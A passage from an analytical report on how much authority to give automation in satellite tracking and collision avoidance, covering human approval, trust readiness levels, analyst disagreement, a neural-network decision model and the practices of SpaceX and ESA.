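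If the tool acts unless stopped, it might announce the plan at 21:05 and start at 21:15. An operator who is still on the phone to the commander at 21:15 misses the chance to object, and the plan runs. The delay therefore has to be long enough for an operator to notice the plan, understand it and object, even on a busy night.

If the tool acts alone, the operator has to set limits in advance. For example, a limit might require the tool to observe each satellite on a watch list at least once an hour. This works without anyone's attention if the foreign satellite is already on the list, but it probably won't be if nobody expected the talks to fail.

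Letting automation act unless it is stopped suits actions that use few resources and are easy to reverse, if stopping is safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Mars rover Curiosity checks its state eight times a second while driving and stops if, for example, it tilts too far. Unlike a stopped rover, a satellite keeps moving after its engine shuts off, which is one reason an abort button can add risk.

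One tool can also have different levels of autonomy for different parts of a job. A scheduler might choose telescopes by itself, require approval before cancelling a search and leave priorities to people. NASA's AEGIS software works somewhat like this on Mars. Scientists specify what they are looking for, and AEGIS picks targets in the rover's images and takes follow-up observations. This division of work is close to what the MACHINA interviewees wanted.

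### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring operators to approve each action lets them apply knowledge that the software lacks and makes a particular person accountable. It also gives them regular practice. Smith and colleagues list loss of skill among the drawbacks of high autonomy, and an operator who has not examined a schedule for months may struggle to write one when the scheduler fails.

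The main argument against having people approve each action is that there are too many. Even at one second each, approving the 18th Space Defense Squadron's 120,000 or more daily orbit updates would take over 33 hours of work a day. One of Smith's interviewees said that large robotic fleets without automation would need "thousands of people coordinating with each other". Speed is also a problem. Another interviewee explained that with low-thrust electric engines, software can make fine corrections before an operator understands what is happening.

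The expected-cost rule can also show when approval prevents enough errors to justify the time it takes:

e × c × L > t

Here e is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, c is the share of those the operator catches, L is the loss from a wrong action, and t is the time lost to checking one action, including any delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of schedule changes are wrong, each wrong change wastes five hours of telescope time, and an operator who spends two minutes on a change catches half of the errors. Each check then saves an average of three minutes of telescope time, so it is worthwhile if an hour of the operator's time is worth the same as an hour of telescope time. If rising volume cuts the check to ten seconds and the operator catches only one error in 50, each check saves about seven seconds, which is less than the time it takes.

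The rule leaves out accountability, but a ten-second approval adds little accountability, because the operator can take the blame for a bad schedule without having had a fair chance to prevent it. A nominal approval may even be worse than none if engineers and commanders check less carefully themselves because they believe someone has examined the plan.

People would use their limited time better by approving the objectives and limits for a whole shift, and individually approving only actions that are rare, costly or hard to reverse. But software would normally pick out these exceptions, and it would classify the two observations in the 21:00 example as ordinary. Operators therefore also need to be able to mark any satellite or type of action for their own review.

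### An experiment with voluntary and forced handover

Asking operators for consent might help even when they have no extra information, because people may keep better track of changes they have chosen. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, where they had to keep a moving circle on target, manage fuel, answer radio calls and respond to warning lights at the same time.

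When a model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high, software could take over one of the tasks and return it when the workload fell. In voluntary sessions, the software suggested each change and the aviator decided whether to accept it. In forced sessions, the software made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it. Half of the sessions of each kind had a transparent display, with a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handover. The other half had a plain display with only the switches for each task.

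The simulation froze at intervals so that aviators could answer questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. Their average results were:

| Measure | Plain, forced | Plain, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state (out of 100) | 62 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Understanding the situation (out of 100) | 70 | 85 | 57 | 82 |
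| Predicting what comes next (out of 100) | 21 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload questionnaire (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Rated trust in the software's performance (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handover raised scores for understanding by 20 points on average (p < 0.001). Part of this increase may come from a question about which tasks had been automated, which people probably remember better if they handed them over themselves. Scores for noticing the current state were about eight points higher with forced handover (p = 0.020).

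Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover also improved trust. Their combined measure differed between voluntary and forced sessions (p = 0.002), but the trust ratings barely changed. Only one individual measure differed significantly: aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated about half as much with voluntary handover. Looking less could reflect justified trust or complacency, and the software was designed to score only about 80% on that task. Aviators in forced sessions also had reason to keep watching a task they might have to take back at any moment.

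Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002) and made aviators worse at multitasking and prediction, and they recommend plain displays for demanding work. But their averages show better multitasking and much better prediction with the transparent display, and almost no difference on the workload questionnaire. They do not explain this conflict, so the paper is weak support for hiding the reasons for a handover.

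The result on understanding is a good reason to ask operators, when there is time, before changing who does a task. It is weaker evidence about approving individual schedules or manoeuvres, because these aviators were consenting to a change in their own duties.

### Limits and plans in the Safe Trusted Autonomy programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme built a prototype interface that lets an operator delegate to automation within limits. The interface is for controlling spacecraft that inspect other satellites at close range, not for tracking objects from the ground. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator would use it.

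The operator first states a preference, such as saving time or fuel. The interface then shows several courses of action, each generated by a differently trained algorithm, with their expected trajectories. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. During the mission, a neural network chooses how the spacecraft moves, and the operator can override it with scripted commands.

The operator also sets limits on matters such as distance from the other satellite, speed, fuel use and battery charge. In the mock-up, each limit is a tile that the operator can switch on or off, adjust, or drag up and down to change its priority. A separate program checks each of the network's commands against these limits. If a command would break one, a common version of this safety filter replaces it with the closest command that would not:

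choose u to minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to every active limit

Suppose the operator has set a maximum approach speed of 0.2 metres per second and the network's command would produce 0.3. The filter reduces the thrust just enough to stay at 0.2, and the mission continues. A planned timeline display would show when the filter changed a command and which limit triggered the change. If this happens often, the operator could infer that the network is in a situation it was not trained for, or that a limit is too strict.

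This design lets operators control priorities without approving every movement, but they can express only the priorities that the interface offers. The team had hoped to let operators change the balance between mission goals during flight, but the method was not mature enough, so operators instead choose a network whose balance was fixed in training. The filter also does not protect against dangers that nobody has defined as limits, or enforce limits that the operator has switched off.

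Hobbs and colleagues connected the interface to a laboratory where drones imitate satellites, and changes to the limits took effect in real time. This shows that the parts work together, but not that operators set sensible limits, notice when to override the network or trust it to the right degree. They planned to study those questions with experienced spacecraft operators, but no results appear to have been published.

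Later work has concentrated on the controller. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) follows a spacecraft-pointing neural network from simulation to a test in orbit, using control research from the programme. It describes a "trust gap" in which people don't trust such systems enough to test them extensively, so the systems don't get the testing needed to establish trust. To close this gap, it proposes adding real processors, hardware and noise in stages before flight, then monitoring the network in orbit. This can give operators better evidence about the controller, but it doesn't determine how they use that evidence.

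A telescope scheduler could use the same design. It might offer three schedules with different amounts of search time, let the operator reserve hours for particular satellites, and report whenever a reservation changes the plan. Nobody appears to have tested this with sensor operators.

### Deciding when a tool is ready for more authority

Organisations can delegate in steps. In shadow mode, software chooses an action but does not carry it out, and operators compare its choice with their own. NASA gradually gave AEGIS more of the planning before allowing it to collect data by itself. The first trial, in December 2009, used a rover that had been on Mars for almost six years, by which point the team could accept more risk. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since 2016.

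*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes starting even earlier, by running a new agent on old data from a similar satellite. It also describes a proposed mission in which software and teams of students would respond to the same events. Such trials can show whether the software makes good choices, but not whether operators will keep checking those choices once the software acts on them.

The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels are an attempt to standardise these steps. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office developed them, and Hobbs and colleagues published them in 2022. They adapt NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which run from a basic idea to a system proven in use, and add a second scale for trust. The technical scale covers evidence that the software works, how realistic its setting is, how finished the code is and how well operators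 can work with it.

| Level | Technical readiness | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has identified a use and some risks, but there is no code | The designer finds the concept's performance acceptable |
| 2 | Research code runs in simple simulations, and the team has identified safety and user concerns | The designer also understands how it performs the task |
| 3 | An early prototype shows basic operation in simulation | A tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable |
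| 4 | A full prototype, with its interface, has run in enough scenarios to characterise its reliability and safety | The tester still does under varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | The prototype works in real time with highly realistic inputs, and operators can see how it decides | An operator finds it acceptable and understandable in simulation |
| 6 | Flight-standard code runs on relevant hardware with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
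| 7 | A prototype works in its final environment or a close imitation | An operator does so in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed all formal tests, and operators can understand and direct it | An operator does so under varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in several programmes, and monitoring continues | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it under those conditions |

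In the paper's example, an autonomous docking system at level 7 is tested in orbit with a simulated partner, so a mistake can't cause a collision. At level 8, two real spacecraft go through the approach in phases, and the software needs operators' permission before each one.

Comparing the two scales can suggest that operators trust an immature system too much or a mature one too little. Under the trust scale, operators must also see the system in conditions that cause errors, which a demonstration might avoid.

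However, the scale sets no thresholds for "acceptable" or "understandable" and does not require anyone to measure reliance. A persuasive tool could reach a high trust level while operators misunderstood it or accepted its mistakes. In what appears to be an editing error, the technical scale's level 7 entry for code repeats the level 3 requirement for early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

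Hobbs and colleagues asked other teams to report on using the levels, whether or not it went well, but no published application appears to exist. The Safe Trusted Autonomy team left it to later research to determine where its own work falls on the scale, and the 2026 paper on testing in orbit uses ordinary technology readiness levels.

The scale could still show gaps in the evidence for SSA tools. MACHINA is apparently operational, which suggests high technical readiness. But trust level 5 requires an operator to judge the tool's performance in at least a simulation, so interviews about what its future users needed can't establish it. The Space Force may have unpublished evaluations.

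## Collision-avoidance decisions by analysts and by models

Before automating the decision to move a satellite, an owner needs to know how well people make it now. Ravi and colleagues gave six analysts the same 30 conjunctions, and all six agreed on only three.

### Six analysts and the same 30 conjunctions

The analysts worked at ESA, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, the satellite company HawkEye 360 and the software company GMV. Ravi and colleagues adapted the cases from an ESA competition and deliberately made them difficult. They changed the objects' assumed size to raise the probability of collision (PoC), moved each closest approach 0.6 days nearer, and looked for cases near common thresholds or with unusual trends.

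For each case, the analysts received the conjunction data messages (CDMs) and a summary of how the main figures had changed. They had to choose "go" (move the satellite) or "no-go" using a last message that arrived at least 1.5 days before closest approach. They assumed the other object could not manoeuvre. They also rated how critical the case was and how easy the decision was, and gave their reasons.

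| Analyst | Manoeuvres out of 30 | Typical reasons to move | Typical reasons not to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | PoC rising, or unstable near the threshold | PoC steadily below the threshold; closest approach still far off |
| 2 | 9 | Miss distance around 100 metres or less; worrying PoC trend | Erratic miss distances; large covariance |
| 3 | 14 | High PoC with a small radial (vertical) separation | Stable separations, even above the threshold; unreliable covariance |
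| 4 | 11 | Small, stable radial separation; PoC that better data could raise | Covariance changing steadily |
| 5 | 5 | High PoC with a small separation and good data; PoC that better data could raise | Heavily diluted PoC |
| 6 | 1 | PoC above 10⁻³; miss distance below 100 metres | Everything else |

All six analysts ranked probability of collision (PoC) first or second among the figures they used, but they differed more in how they interpreted it. Analyst 1 saw an unstable PoC near the threshold as a reason to manoeuvre, while Analyst 2 took erratic miss distances as a reason not to. Analyst 4 would manoeuvre if better data could raise a diluted PoC. Analyst 5 sometimes did the same, but not when the PoC was heavily diluted, because the large uncertainty would make the manoeuvre expensive.

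Agreement between pairs of analysts ranged from 37% to 87%, but these figures depend partly on how often each analyst chose to manoeuvre. Analysts 5 and 6 agreed most often, at 87%. They chose so few manoeuvres that picking the same number at random would have produced about 81% agreement. Analysts 3 and 4 agreed least often, at 37%, although they chose similar numbers of manoeuvres. Random picks would have produced about 51% agreement. With only 30 cases, chance could explain why they fell below that, but they were clearly not applying the same standard.

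The counts and agreement rates together also show which choices overlapped. Analyst 6's only manoeuvre was one of Analyst 5's five, and all five were among Analyst 4's 11. These three analysts could have ranked the cases by danger in the same way but set different thresholds for manoeuvring. A different threshold can't explain the choices of Analyst 1, who chose 17 manoeuvres but not the one Analyst 6 chose.

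### What a threshold implies about costs

Some of the disagreement is about how bad losing a satellite is compared with manoeuvring it. Four of the five organisations used a PoC threshold of 10⁻⁴ and one used 10⁻³. Under the expected-cost rule, the higher threshold treats losing the satellite as 1,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, instead of 10,000 times. If the PoC is 5 × 10⁻⁴, an owner with the lower threshold should move and one with the higher threshold should not, even if both have read the data correctly. A higher threshold can be justified for a satellite that is short of fuel or has to stop observing whenever it manoeuvres.

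SpaceX uses a collision-probability threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for its Starlink satellites, which implies that the loss from a collision is about 3.3 million times the cost of a manoeuvre. Taken literally, a manoeuvre at that threshold to avoid a $3.3 million loss would be justified only if it cost less than a dollar. The ratio is easier to understand if the loss includes debris spreading through the rest of the fleet, and if individual manoeuvres take no analyst time.

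Small risks also add up across a large fleet. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. If each had removed a risk of exactly 3 × 10⁻⁷, they would have prevented about 0.06 collisions, or one every eight years at that rate. The true figure could be higher, since many PoCs were presumably above the threshold, or lower, since SpaceX also moves satellites based on miss distance.

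Other disagreements were about the risk itself. An analyst who moves the satellite because an unstable PoC of 6 × 10⁻⁵ might be too low is in effect using a higher estimate than the one reported, while an analyst who ignores a PoC of 2 × 10⁻⁴ because the covariance looks unreliable is using a lower one. Either judgment could be right, but the two would contradict each other if made about the same conjunction.

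Timing probably contributed too. The organisations normally base their decision on a message received 12 to 48 hours before closest approach, so some of the analysts would usually have waited for more data. A "no-go" could therefore have meant "not yet", an answer the survey did not offer. No analyst saw the same case twice, and Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide borderline cases differently on different days, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in individual analysts' decisions.

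### Turning the analysts' choices into rules

Ravi and colleagues then wrote a set of if–then rules to imitate each analyst. The copy of Analyst 6 has one rule, which is to move if the PoC exceeded 10⁻³ in any of the last three messages. The copy of Analyst 2 recommends moving in any of these situations:

- The miss distance is below 150 metres.
- The miss distance is below 1 km, and the PoC exceeded 10⁻⁴ in any of the last three messages.
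- The miss distance is below 500 metres, and the PoC has risen significantly to more than 8 × 10⁻⁵.

Each copy matched its analyst in all 30 cases. This is weak evidence that the copies captured how the analysts think, because Ravi and colleagues wrote the rules to fit those same cases, and many other sets of rules could presumably have fitted them too. They needed four rules to reproduce Analyst 5's five manoeuvres. Analysts 4, 5 and 6 all ranked the time left before closest approach joint first in importance, but only Analyst 1's copy uses it.

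Another way to handle the disagreement is to combine the analysts' choices into one answer, which Ravi and colleagues did with Dempster–Shafer theory. Jaunzemis also used this theory because it can leave some evidence uncommitted. The combined answer was to manoeuvre in two cases and not to manoeuvre in 26, with two ties. When they left out Analyst 6, who used a different threshold, the number of manoeuvres rose to six.

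The weights also favoured not manoeuvring. An analyst's judgement that no manoeuvre was needed always counted as 0.95, however hard the decision had been. A judgement in favour of moving counted as 0.95 only if the case was both very critical and easy to decide, and otherwise as 0.75 or 0.6. If one analyst counts as 0.75 for moving and another as 0.95 for staying, the method gives 0.13 to moving and 0.83 to staying, with the rest uncommitted. It also treats the analysts as independent sources, although they all read the same messages. The combined answer is a useful summary of the analysts' opinions, but it doesn't show what would have happened.

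### A network trained on simulated conjunctions

Ravi and colleagues simulated 8,000 conjunctions so that they would know the outcomes. They fixed where the two objects would be at closest approach, worked backwards 65 hours, and generated the readings that 25 ground sensors might have made during that time. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that NASA's collision-risk team had also tried, on 6,400 of the conjunctions and kept the other 1,600 for testing. The network received ten quantities from each of three messages, the last about 1.5 days before closest approach.

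Precision is the share of recommended manoeuvres that were needed, and recall is the share of collisions for which the model recommended a manoeuvre. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision on simulated cases | Recall on simulated cases | F1 on simulated cases | Network's F1 against this analyst's 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 | – |
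| Copy of Analyst 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Copy of Analyst 2 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Copy of Analyst 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Copy of Analyst 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Copy of Analyst 5 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Copy of Analyst 6 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The network did far better than the copies of the analysts on the simulated cases, but it had been trained on 6,400 conjunctions simulated in the same way. The copies were based on 30 conjunctions of a different kind, as Ravi and colleagues point out. These scores therefore don't show that the network would beat the analysts themselves.

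The simulation counted any pass within 50 metres as a "collision", a distance much larger than the combined size of most pairs of objects. If two objects had a combined radius of 10 metres and passes were spread evenly across a circle of 50-metre radius, only 4% would be actual hits. The test therefore measured how well the network recognised very close passes.

The network's low scores against the analysts are hard to interpret. The scores imply that it recommended eight manoeuvres in the 30 cases. Analyst 6 chose only one, so even a model whose eight recommendations included that case could score no higher than 0.22, which is what the network scored. The network disagreed with the analysts about as much as they disagreed among themselves. When the analysts are scored against each other in the same way, Analysts 4 and 5 score 0.63, Analysts 3 and 4 score 0.24, and Analysts 1 and 6 score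 zero.

### Why the network hardly used PoC

To find out which inputs mattered, Ravi and colleagues replaced each one in turn with its average value and measured how far F1 fell. The network depended most on distances, especially the radial separation and the separation at right angles to the orbit. Replacing the probability of collision made very little difference, although the analysts considered it one of the most important figures.

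This is partly because the simulation defined collisions by distance. But an earlier network, trained without distance-based labels, gave a similar result. Ravi, Zollo and Fiedler (2023) trained it on 200 cases that DLR analysts had judged, and PoC ranked 14th of 16 inputs (*AI for Satellite Collision Avoidance*).

Another likely reason is that the inputs overlap. The newer network also received the maximum PoC, the separations and part of the covariance, which together contain much of the information used to calculate PoC, so removing PoC would take away little information. The test shows that this network could work without PoC, but not that analysts are wrong to use it.

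### When collisions are rare

Half of the simulated conjunctions were collisions. With that mix, a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.93 mean that the network wrongly recommended a manoeuvre in about 17.7% of the misses. Suppose that recall and this false-alarm rate stay the same while collisions become rarer. If π is the share of conjunctions that are collisions, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = 0.93π / (0.93π + 0.177 × (1 − π))

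| Share of conjunctions that are collisions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

At one in 10,000, the network would recommend about 1,900 manoeuvres for every collision it caught. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because every simulated miss was within 500 metres and most real conjunctions should be easier to dismiss. But the simulated measurements had well-behaved errors and included no solar storms, wrong matches or unexpected manoeuvres, any of which could make a network less accurate in practice.

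The network can still be useful despite its low precision. An owner with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ accepts thousands of unnecessary manoeuvres to prevent one collision. In the last row, the chance of a collision is about one in 1,900 for a conjunction that the network flags, which is above that threshold, and about one in 118,000 for one that it does not flag, which is below it. If the assumptions hold, the expected-cost rule supports following the network in both cases.

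It is more important to test whether the network performs better than PoC alone. The closest comparison in the study is the copy of Analyst 6, which applies a PoC threshold of 10⁻³ and nothing else. Its precision was 0.84, the same as the network's, but it missed 67% of the collisions, compared with 7% for the network. A lower threshold would have missed fewer, but Ravi and colleagues do not report how a plain threshold of 10⁻⁴ performed on the same cases.

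### What trust can be calibrated against

The analysts' choices are a poor standard for calibrating trust in a model. A model that made exactly the same choices as Analyst 1 would look badly wrong to Analyst 6. Operators can't rely on how sure the experts feel either. Most of the six analysts rated one of the 30 cases as easy, but the group split three to three on whether to move the spacecraft.

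Estimating the risk of a collision is separate from deciding what risk to accept. Operators can partly test the estimate, because when nobody moves a satellite, later tracking shows roughly how far apart the two objects passed. An owner could run the network on a few hundred real conjunctions and compare its recommendations with those distances. Each would provide some evidence, but the closest passes, which matter most, would still be rare.

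The owner chooses how much risk is acceptable, so there is no correct answer to compare the tool's recommendation with. The owner can only check that the tool applies that choice consistently. For example, testers could resubmit a conjunction with trivial changes and see whether the recommendation changes. They could also make a manoeuvre less burdensome while keeping everything else the same, and check that the tool never switches from recommending the manoeuvre to recommending against it.

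The evidence supports some trust in the network's ability to recognise very close passes in clean, simulated data, which is a narrower task than collision avoidance. It gives little indication of how the network would handle a satellite whose owner has not shared its plans, and no indication of how much fuel a mission should use to reduce a small risk.

### Filter, second opinion or replacement

Four of the five organisations told Ravi and colleagues that automating the decision would help, and the sooner the better. The fifth thought it would be valuable later. Three considered the decision deterministic and therefore possible to automate, while two thought software might serve as a filter or a second opinion. The organisations' choices suggest that any such rules would differ between them. The analysts also worried about unusual cases, about factors in manoeuvre planning that are hard to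 quantify, and about coordination with other satellites. Some expected people to supervise the decision for the foreseeable future because a mistake could be so serious.

If software only filters conjunctions, the main danger is that it discards a real collision before an analyst sees it. In tests by Ravi and colleagues, the rule-based copies missed between 49% and 72% of the simulated collisions, which is evidence against the team's suggestion that the copies could be used as filters. The network would be a better filter, since it missed 7% and, under the same false-alarm assumption, would remove about 82% of the harmless conjunctions from the queue. An owner could reduce the danger further by having the filter recheck each discarded conjunction whenever a new message arrives.

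Using the network as a second opinion saves less work, because the analyst still has to review every case. The network disagreed with Analyst 6 in seven of the 30 cases and with Analyst 1 in 15. Disagreements could prompt a useful second look, and that many might be manageable if they occurred only in difficult cases. A second opinion would not help when an unrealistic covariance misled both the network and the analyst. The analyst should decide before seeing the network's recommendation, to avoid deferring to it.

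Replacing the analyst requires the most evidence, because nobody would catch a missed collision or a needless manoeuvre. The network's results on simulated cases are not enough. The network also decides only whether to move, so an owner would still need a way to plan the manoeuvre and coordinate with the other satellite's owner. The best argument for replacement is speed, which matters most when a conjunction becomes dangerous at the last moment.

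### Who decides in late 2026

SpaceX has gone furthest in handing the decision to software. According to SpaceNews, early operational Starlink satellites had made 21 autonomous avoidance manoeuvres, all to avoid objects that could not manoeuvre. Starlink satellites now make more than 1,000 a day, many to avoid other companies' satellites. In the latest six-month report, the ten objects they avoided most often were all other operators' satellites and accounted for 13,541 manoeuvres.

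SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 to show why speed matters. Until five hours before closest approach, another company's satellite was expected to pass a Starlink satellite at about 9,000 metres. The other satellite then manoeuvred, and its owner had not shared the plan. The predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system, Stargaze, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour. SpaceX writes that the avoidance might have failed if it had required human approval.

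None of the organisations in Ravi's survey would have seen this danger in time under their normal schedules, which rely on messages from at least 12 hours before closest approach. But an on-call analyst who received the new prediction promptly might have approved a manoeuvre within five hours. The case is therefore a strong argument against slow tracking and slow approval, but a weaker one against requiring an analyst's approval at all. The account also comes from SpaceX's own announcement promoting Stargaze. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that the company opened the service to other satellite owners in August 2026.

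People still have a role in SpaceX's system. SpaceX says on its Starlink web page for satellite operators that its collision-avoidance staff are available at all hours, and it reports coordinating with other owners hundreds of times in six months. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two sides often divide responsibility by time. The other owner moves its satellite if there is plenty of time left, and SpaceX handles any remaining risk closer to the encounter. If one side fails to act, the other still has a chance to do so.

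SpaceX also complains that some owners share physically impossible trajectories or covariances that are much too small. An automated threshold applied to such data would produce a precise answer from wrong inputs. When SpaceX can't reach the owner in a high-risk case, it takes responsibility for moving its own satellite.

ESA involves people more closely in each decision. In *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, Schaus, Weber and colleagues describe software that computes the risk and drafts an avoidance manoeuvre when the PoC exceeds a threshold. Analysts monitor the process and help decide what to do. The team that protects the Sentinel satellites receives automatic alerts on its own on-call phone and writes a short report on every case it escalates. New members must pass a theory test and a simulated exercise.

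The team's work on Sentinel-1B, a satellite that ESA was retiring, shows what analysts can add to a threshold. The satellite was lowering its orbit with unusually large burns, and small errors in them could shift its position by about 8 km a day. Allowing for those errors enlarged the covariance and diluted the PoC, so dangerous conjunctions could appear without warning after a burn. The team therefore also calculated a worst case within realistic limits. As a result, it changed one set of burns because of a conjunction it would otherwise have missed, and warned the flight controllers about another risk that never materialised.

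ESA's CREAM project is developing more automation for collision avoidance. In August 2025, ESA's *CREAM* (2025) described a ground system that could issue alerts and design manoeuvres for people to carry out, while tests in orbit were still in preparation. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) presents a collision tool as decision support. The tool uses machine learning to predict later messages and recommends a way to avoid the collision. Satellite owners are to try the system in shadow operations before they adopt it.

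ESA and SpaceX also deal with early uncertainty differently. SpaceX accepts many manoeuvres at very small PoCs. ESA wants to shorten the time between deciding and manoeuvring so that people can wait for better data. Nathan Benz, the project manager of NASA's Starling satellites, says his team occasionally makes a manoeuvre that it would have found unnecessary if it could have waited. Waiting works only if the satellite can then respond quickly. According to ESA's *SDM compliance evolution*, fewer than half of the early-stage satellite projects it assessed met the requirement for reacting to collision alerts in time.

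DLR remains close to the traditional arrangement. Its *Collision avoidance* describes software that combines each new message with the latest orbit of DLR's own satellite and gives the results to operators, who decide what to do. The commercial tool described in *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar's Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations* (Budoni, Thorn and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the decision to the user. It shows the possible manoeuvres and their trade-offs, and works out the detailed thruster commands only after the user has decided to move.

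Coordination becomes harder when both satellites choose their own manoeuvres. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues concluded in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023) that highly automated constellations can operate safely with existing methods, except near other highly automated constellations. If both satellites move without knowing the other's plan, they could create a new conjunction. NASA and SpaceX tested a solution with Starling, a group of four small satellites. Starling used SpaceX's screening service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. The test showed that software can settle which satellite should move, without phone calls or emails, at least when both owners have agreed on the rules beforehand.
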